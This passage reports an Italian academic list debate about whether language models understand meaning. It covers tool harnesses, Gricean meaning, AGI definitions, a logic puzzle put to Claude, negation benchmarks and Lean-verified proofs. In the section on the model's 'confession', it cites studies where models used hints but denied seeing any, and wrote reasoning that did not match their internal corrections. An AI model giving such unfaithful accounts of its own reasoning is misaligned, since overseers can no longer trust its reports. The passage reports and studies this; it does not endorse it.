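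Vetere wrote within a couple of hours that he obviously wouldn't sign. He argued that current systems no longer simply predict the next token, and that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now differ less in their underlying models than in the harness, the software that runs the model's loops, calls tools and manages its context. His second reason was the flat earth argument that people rely on texts too, so a lack of direct access can't by itself separate machines from people. Later that day he also objected to the petition's form, saying that its promoters were rallying scientists behind an opinion and that a survey would have been more honest. Nardelli had already told Attardi that nobody was imposing anything and that several dozen colleagues agreed with the letter.

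Attardi refused to sign too. Nobody has defined understanding "in the human sense", so Attardi considered the question badly posed, and he thought a single counterexample would refute the claim about reorganizing. He believed he had given several. Tesio and Nardelli asked for reproducible ones, and Nardelli was still asking on 10 May. Part of the trouble is that "reorganizing" is vague. In one sense, a new mathematical proof only reorganizes what the axioms already contain. If that counts as reorganizing, the letter's claim applies to mathematicians too, and if it doesn't, a model that finds a new proof refutes the claim.

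### Tomorrow's weather in Paris

Nardelli replied that text-generating platforms are built on language models, so their output comes from those models, and the other components are extras that don't change the platforms' basic nature. He cited a news report that OpenAI's researchers had found false outputs unavoidable. The study, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, supports his argument less than the headline does. They wrote that such errors are inevitable only in base models, the product of the first stage of training, and that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build from a database of answers, a calculator and a rule to reply "I don't know" to everything else. That supports Vetere's distinction between a model and a system.

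On the morning of 8 May Vetere answered that Nardelli might as well say that cars move on wheels and are therefore wheels. He then proposed a small experiment. Ask Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, what the weather will be like in Paris tomorrow. It will answer something like this: Saturday should be sunny, with a high of 24°C and a 20% chance of rain, rising to 45% on Sunday. Could a system produce that by predicting tokens, Vetere asked, and what statistics do we have about the future? He described the process as follows:

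1. The software classifies the request as a question about the weather.
2. It identifies suitable tools, in this case weather services.
3. It extracts the details they need, "Paris" and "tomorrow".
4. It calls the services and compares their results.
5. It passes a summary to Sonnet, probably with an instruction to word an answer based strictly on those data.

Vetere wrote that by then, chance can affect at most the wording of the answer. Whether the answer is true depends on the weather services, the same ones Nardelli consults.

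The question about the future is weaker than it sounds, because a 20% chance of rain is a prediction that meteorologists compute from past and present measurements. A language model without tools could also predict the weather in Paris, and would do reasonably well by giving the average for May. It would have to get this morning's measurements from outside.

Silvia Crafa, another member of the list, asked whether one could say that the system predicts that the "most probable token" is whatever the weather service returns, so that probabilistic correlations still underlie the whole process. Vetere replied that classifying the request and extracting its details are certainly probabilistic, though small, light models presumably do both. But he took the link between a type of request and its tools to be deterministic.

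Crafa's account is closer to how such systems usually work. Developers give the language model a description of each tool, and the model itself generates the call as a string of tokens, such as "weather, Paris, 9 May". The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. *Building effective agents*, the 2024 Anthropic article that Vetere had cited, describes models that select their own tools and write their own search queries. Vetere had also pointed to half a million lines of leaked code, but these belong to Claude Code, a programming assistant. They are better evidence of how large a harness can be than of how a chatbot answers a question about the weather.

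The division of labour is easier to see in a formula. Let x be the question, c the call, d the data that come back and y the answer:

P(y | x) = Σ_c Σ_d P(c | x) · Q(d | c) · P(y | x, c, d)

The language model supplies both P's, by predicting tokens as usual. Q comes from the weather service, which relies on thermometers and satellites. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model calls the service correctly 98% of the time and reports the data correctly 99% of the time, and that the forecast is right 80% of the time. If any failure makes the answer wrong, the user gets a correct answer in 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78% of cases. Most of the errors come from the forecast, as Vetere's account implies, but the model can still cause one by requesting the weather for Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France.

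This refutes the letter if the letter describes deployed systems, because it denies them access to the world and any means of checking, and they can look things up. If the letter describes language models, the Paris example doesn't refute it, because the forecast reaches Sonnet as more tokens and the model would word an invented temperature just as smoothly. Vetere is right that a whole can have properties that one of its parts lacks, so the model doesn't automatically have the system's access to Paris. The octopus would be in a similar position if a second cable brought it thermometer readings from A's island. It could report the temperature accurately, and with enough readings and enough complaints from A about the heat, it might begin to connect the two. Bender and Koller would presumably have to count this as partial grounding.

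The example doesn't answer critics who think models lack something other than access to the world, such as Tesio, who is much more hostile to the models than Vetere. Tesio wrote that attaching sensors to software isn't difficult, and that Google has far more of them than any living creature. If access to the physical world were the only thing missing, Google would have built a general intelligence years ago. For him, words have meaning when somebody chooses them to convey a thought, and giving a model access to a weather service can't add that.

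### Naming and imitation

On 10 May Vetere explained the quarrel in philosophical terms. The letter's promoters, he wrote, subscribe to Aristotelian realism, in which reality is the same for everyone and words only have to name things. Their opponents, knowingly or not, are open to the idea that language may be partly or entirely imitation and repetition. On this second view, a parrot is not a bad model of a speaker. Vetere traced the view from David Hume to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and included Wittgenstein as someone who fits this tradition in his own way.

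Vetere called the realist critique naive. He also found it technically debatable, at least in the letter's wording, but thought it revealed a real problem about what grounds meaning. Some uses of language, such as the law, need a meaning guaranteed in advance, and he thought this need remains however well a neural network performs.

The diagnosis only loosely fits the people involved. Nardelli's appeal to bodily experience is a richer view than naming. Attardi, on the other side, wanted to keep philosophy out of the debate entirely, because nobody can measure or falsify a claim about human understanding. Yet he had also taken a bold philosophical position when he wrote that scientific descriptions of physics and chemistry, together with literary descriptions of human experience, give AI a rich enough basis to understand the structure of the world.

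On 16 May Attardi extended the charge of naivety to Bender. He called her definition of understanding a regression of more than two thousand years, to Plato, and said it ignored two centuries of debate, including Frege and Wittgenstein. His example was "The present king of France is bald", which people understand even though France has no king and so nothing in the world corresponds to the subject. He added that the same is true of all abstract concepts.

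The example comes from Bertrand Russell, who discussed it in 1905, and Russell's solution doesn't help Attardi much. Russell took the sentence to claim that exactly one thing is now king of France and that this thing is bald:

∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

Nothing in the formula names a king, so the sentence has a meaning and is false. But K still has to stand for being king of France and B for being bald, and those are connections between words and the world. Bender and Koller have an easier reply, since for them the things outside language are intentions, and people can intend to say something about a king who doesn't exist. Wittgenstein gives Attardi better support, because he tied the meaning of a word to its use, and a model learns from an enormous written record of use. But in one of Wittgenstein's own examples of use, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one,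 which is an action that a text can only describe.

Vetere answered the next day that Bender, as far as he could tell, follows the British philosopher Paul Grice, who published "Meaning" in 1957. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on her hearers, such as a belief, by getting them to recognize that intention. This is a fairer account of Bender than Attardi's, and it implies that she doesn't hold the naming realism Vetere had diagnosed a week earlier. Tesio objected that the 2020 paper cites only a later article by Grice and that the parrots paper doesn't cite him at all, but Grice's intentions clearly resemble Bender and Koller's communicative intents. Vetere complained that the list was having a discussion half a century old, and suggested that there might now be new evidence. Tesio wouldn't accept a model's output as evidence about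 meaning, because he thought that calling it meaningful already redefined the word.

### Spitting on AGI

In September, Vetere (2026) turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Sputiamo sull'AGI* ("Let's spit on AGI"). The title alludes to Carla Lonzi, the Italian feminist who spat on Hegel in a 1970 essay because his dialectic of master and slave had no place for women. Vetere grants that AI systems already perform extraordinarily well in translation, programming, scientific analysis and mathematics, but he credits the whole system rather than just the language model that usually underlies it. The system includes several stages of training, selected data, extra computation while answering, structured search, programs that verify results, formal languages, memory and external tools. He writes that whether engineers build this scaffolding into the training or add it afterwards matters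 little for his argument.

Whether a model relies on a tool during training or in use matters a good deal to the earlier dispute about models and systems. A model needs a weather service whenever a user asks about the weather, but it needs a proof-checking program only during training, because it keeps the skill it acquired. The more scaffolding developers move into training, the less Vetere can attribute a system's abilities to parts outside the model.

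His main target is the word "general", which he considers the most obscure of the three in the name. He starts with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined the intelligence of an agent π as its success across all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. No algorithm can compute K in general, so the exact score can't be computed. Vetere concludes that the formula gives nobody a practical way to recognize AGI. He then cites OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's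 agreements with Microsoft defined it as systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profits. He writes that the term's meaning has shifted from the theory of computation to work and then to profit, and that it comes dangerously close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk with only a loose relation to truth.

Of these definitions, only the charter's is really vague. Legg and Hutter's is exact but impossible to compute, and anyone with the accounts could check the $100 billion figure, though it measures earnings, not intelligence. Vetere's better argument is the ancient paradox of the heap. If generality is a sum of particular skills, which added skill turns the collection into a general intelligence? He anticipates and accepts the reply that people also need years of special training to prove theorems, but says it doesn't answer the question. He also accepts that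 people can use a vague word without a boundary. The paradox is therefore awkward for anyone who expects to announce the day AGI arrives, but much less so for someone who says only that one system is more general than another. Legg and Hutter's formula measures that difference of degree and sets no threshold.

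## Why Vetere wants meaning guaranteed by logic

Guido Vetere raised the need for a meaning guaranteed in advance on the Nexa list on 10 May 2026. That need rests on the difference between explaining what words meant *ex post*, after somebody has used them, and guaranteeing it *ex ante*, before anyone relies on them. His one example of a use that needs the guarantee is law. He wrote that the guarantee concerns the "title" of meaning and not its "fact", a metaphor that seems to come from property law. A thief has a bicycle in fact but has no title to it, however well he rides it. Similarly, even if a model has used "waiver" correctly a million times, nobody is entitled to count on the next use.

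An invented contract clause, "The tenant may keep a dog unless the landlord objects in writing within ten days," shows the difference. The tenant asks on Monday 2 March 2026, and the landlord objects by email on Friday 13 March. If the ten days are calendar days, they ended on the 12th, so the objection is too late and the tenant may keep the dog. If they are working days, they run until the 16th, and the objection is valid provided that an email counts as writing. A judge can settle both points afterwards and give reasons, and a language model could probably offer a sensible reading too, but the tenant wants to know before buying the dog. A clause defining "days" as calendar days and "writing" as including email would settle both points in advance.

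Law is a less tidy example than Vetere suggests. Lawyers deliberately use terms like "reasonable notice" and "good faith" because they can't foresee every case, and they leave the courts to work out what the terms require. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which doesn't settle whether a toy car is a vehicle. In such cases the law guarantees only that somebody has the authority to decide. Programming is a purer example. In assembly language, which Tesio mentioned in the same exchange, a term has its meaning because the programmers of the translating software decided which bytes it would produce.

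### The journal puzzle

In *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico* ("Neurosymbolic confessions of a language model"), Vetere (2026) published a conversation he had with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about a small logic problem. A journal issue may appear on Friday only if the scientific review is complete and either all the authors approve or the director grants a waiver. The authors can approve only if somebody has told them about the corrections, and the director can grant a waiver only if an independent assessor has given a favourable opinion. Nobody told the authors about the corrections, but the issue came out on Friday in keeping with the rules. Which condition was fulfilled?

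Let P stand for "the issue appeared on Friday under the rules", R for the completed review, A for the authors' approval, W for the waiver, C for communicating the corrections and O for the favourable opinion. The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first five lines are the rules and the facts, and the rest follow from them:

1. P → (R ∧ (A ∨ W))
2. A → C
3. W → O
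4. ¬C
5. P
6. ¬A, from 2 and 4, since approval requires something that didn't happen
7. R ∧ (A ∨ W), from 1 and 5
8. R, from 7
9. A ∨ W, from 7
10. W, from 6 and 9, since only one alternative is left
11. O, from 3 and 10

So the director granted a waiver, the assessor's opinion was favourable and the review was complete. Six letters allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of true and false, and only one makes all five premises true. This result depends on the direction of the first arrow. If the rules had listed what is enough for publication, instead of what publication needs, the first premise would be (R ∧ (A ∨ W)) → P. Six combinations would then satisfy the premises, and the waiver would be true in only two of them.

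Opus gave the right answer, including the opinion and the review. When Vetere asked how it had reached the conclusion, it named two classical patterns, *modus tollens* for line 6 and the disjunctive syllogism for line 10, and said the decisive point was distinguishing necessary conditions from sufficient ones. When he asked about tools, it said it had not used web search, code, a logic solver or any other tool.

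Vetere concludes that a model can offer formal guarantees of correctness only if it stops being opaque and can express itself in symbols. He is asking for a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit logical rules or formal representations. In this example, the network would translate the Italian text into premises 1 to 5 and pass them to a solver. To test W, the solver would add ¬W to the premises and search for truth values that make them all true. It would find none, because ¬W and ¬A contradict line 9, which proves W. The network would then translate the result back into Italian.

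Vetere's own wording shows where such a system can go wrong. He wrote that at least one "of the following conditions" must hold, and then gave a list of three points, of which the rules about corrections and about the assessor are the second and third. Taken literally, this makes all three points alternatives:

P → (R ∧ ((A ∨ W) ∨ (A → C) ∨ (W → O)))

The part after R is now true whatever happens. If there is neither approval nor waiver, then A is false, so "A only if C" is true. Publication therefore needs only the review, and we can't conclude anything about a waiver. A solver would process this formula correctly and report that it can't derive W. Opus took the list as Vetere obviously meant it, as most human readers would. The solver can't check that interpretation, because it starts from the formula.

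### What the confession is worth

One correct answer guarantees very little about the next. Suppose a model gets a fraction p of such puzzles wrong. The chance that it gets n of them right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and by the usual convention a tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. A single success rules out only error rates above 95%. After 3,000 successes in a row, the tester can rule out rates above 0.1%. Attardi had asked for evidence of this kind in May, when he wrote that people should judge the technology through thorough, large-scale tests that anyone can interpret without prejudice. For most purposes that is enough, and nobody demands a proof that a human editor will apply the rules correctly. But the tester's figure holds only for puzzles like those in the test, whereas the derivation holds for every journal with these rules.

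What Opus wrote about *modus tollens* is also weak evidence of how it got the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models demonstrably used hints in a question but wrote that they saw none. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds cases of "silent error correction", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the written reasoning. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Opus probably didn't need it for a puzzle this small, and it gave its account only afterwards, because Vetere asked. People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the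 pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

The sincerity of the confession matters less than the title of the post suggests. The account deserves little trust as a report of what happened in the network, but it is a valid proof that a reader can check line by line, even if the network arrived at the waiver in some other way. The remark about tools can be checked against better evidence, since the harness can log every tool the model calls.

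### The devil's syllable

The derivation depends on a "not" in line 4. Vetere's February 2026 essay on negation, "La sillaba del demonio che ci salva dalle macchine" ("The demon's syllable that saves us from the machines"), begins with negation's bad reputation and with Goethe's Mephistopheles, who introduces himself as the spirit that always denies. Models still have trouble with negation, which gives some support to the title's claim.

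In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to avoid. In the open models, the researchers found that "not" lowers the score of "Madrid" and raises the score of a favoured answer of the same kind, such as "Paris", but if the shift is too small, the model still answers "Madrid".

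Suppose, with invented figures, that Madrid scores 10 and Paris 4 for the plain question, and 7 and 6 for the negated one. Yoon and colleagues trained a model towards scores that stretch this shift by a factor β:

z_target = z_plain + β · (z_negated − z_plain)

With β = 2, Madrid gets 10 − 6 = 4 and Paris gets 4 + 4 = 8, so Paris wins. In one of Google's open Gemma models, the training raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. This counts against Vetere, because much of the fault disappeared without any symbolic logic. The question about Spain is also odd, and many people would take the "not" for a typo. The test did not include the strongest current models.

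In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong continuation. The models chose the right one 45% to 58% of the time, which is about chance. Yet they do compute something like negation, since in more than 95% of cases the negation moved the scores in the right direction, though often not far enough. Later layers often overrode it by promoting the familiar association, in this case "bird". When the researchers disabled attention in those layers, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

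Another finding would help Vetere's case more. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differs dramatically depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not". In propositional logic both become ¬, so a solver is guaranteed to handle them identically, provided that both phrasings have been translated correctly.

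### Five pages and three proof checkers

Mathematics already has the arrangement Vetere wants. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that an internal Claude model had found. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator T on a space H has a closed subspace M, other than the zero point and the whole of H, that T maps into itself. A bounded linear operator is a rule that transforms the points of H without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor.

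T(M) ⊆ M

In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, the answer is yes. Every matrix has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the line through that vector serves as M. For separable Hilbert spaces of infinite dimension, the question stayed open for decades. The five-page counterexample proves that the answer there is no, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research").

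Checking the proof doesn't require knowing how the network found the construction, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The release includes a version in Lean, a formal language that makes every step of a proof explicit enough for a small program, called a kernel, to check. The checking site Go Check Yourself rebuilt everything from scratch, and three different kernels accepted it, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors found no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean, and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

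The auditors also unfolded the definitions in the formal statement to see whether it was about Hilbert spaces, a check no kernel can do for them. Mathematicians have long had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a wider class, so a proof about those could have passed all three kernels without answering the open question. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the statement was the right one. The journal's bulleted list raised the same problem. A checker certifies that the conclusion follows from what somebody wrote down, and people still have to compare that with what they meant.

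Certification can also come long after discovery. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In September 2026, Claude turned the 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). Vetere had recommended formal descriptions in 2021 as an alternative to ever larger neural networks, but large networks can now write those descriptions.

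Extending the argument from mathematics to law is harder. "Hilbert space" has an agreed definition that auditors can spell out, but "in writing" has none until the landlord and the tenant agree on one. Translating the clause into symbols doesn't supply a definition, because a solver derives W in the same way whatever the letter stands for. By Vetere's own theory of the sign, the solver therefore works with signifiers alone and has even less connection to journals than Opus has. It guarantees that true premises lead to true conclusions, but what the words in the premises refer to depends on the people who agreed on them. Still, translating the tenancy clause into logic before the dog moves in would probably make both parties notice the missing definition.
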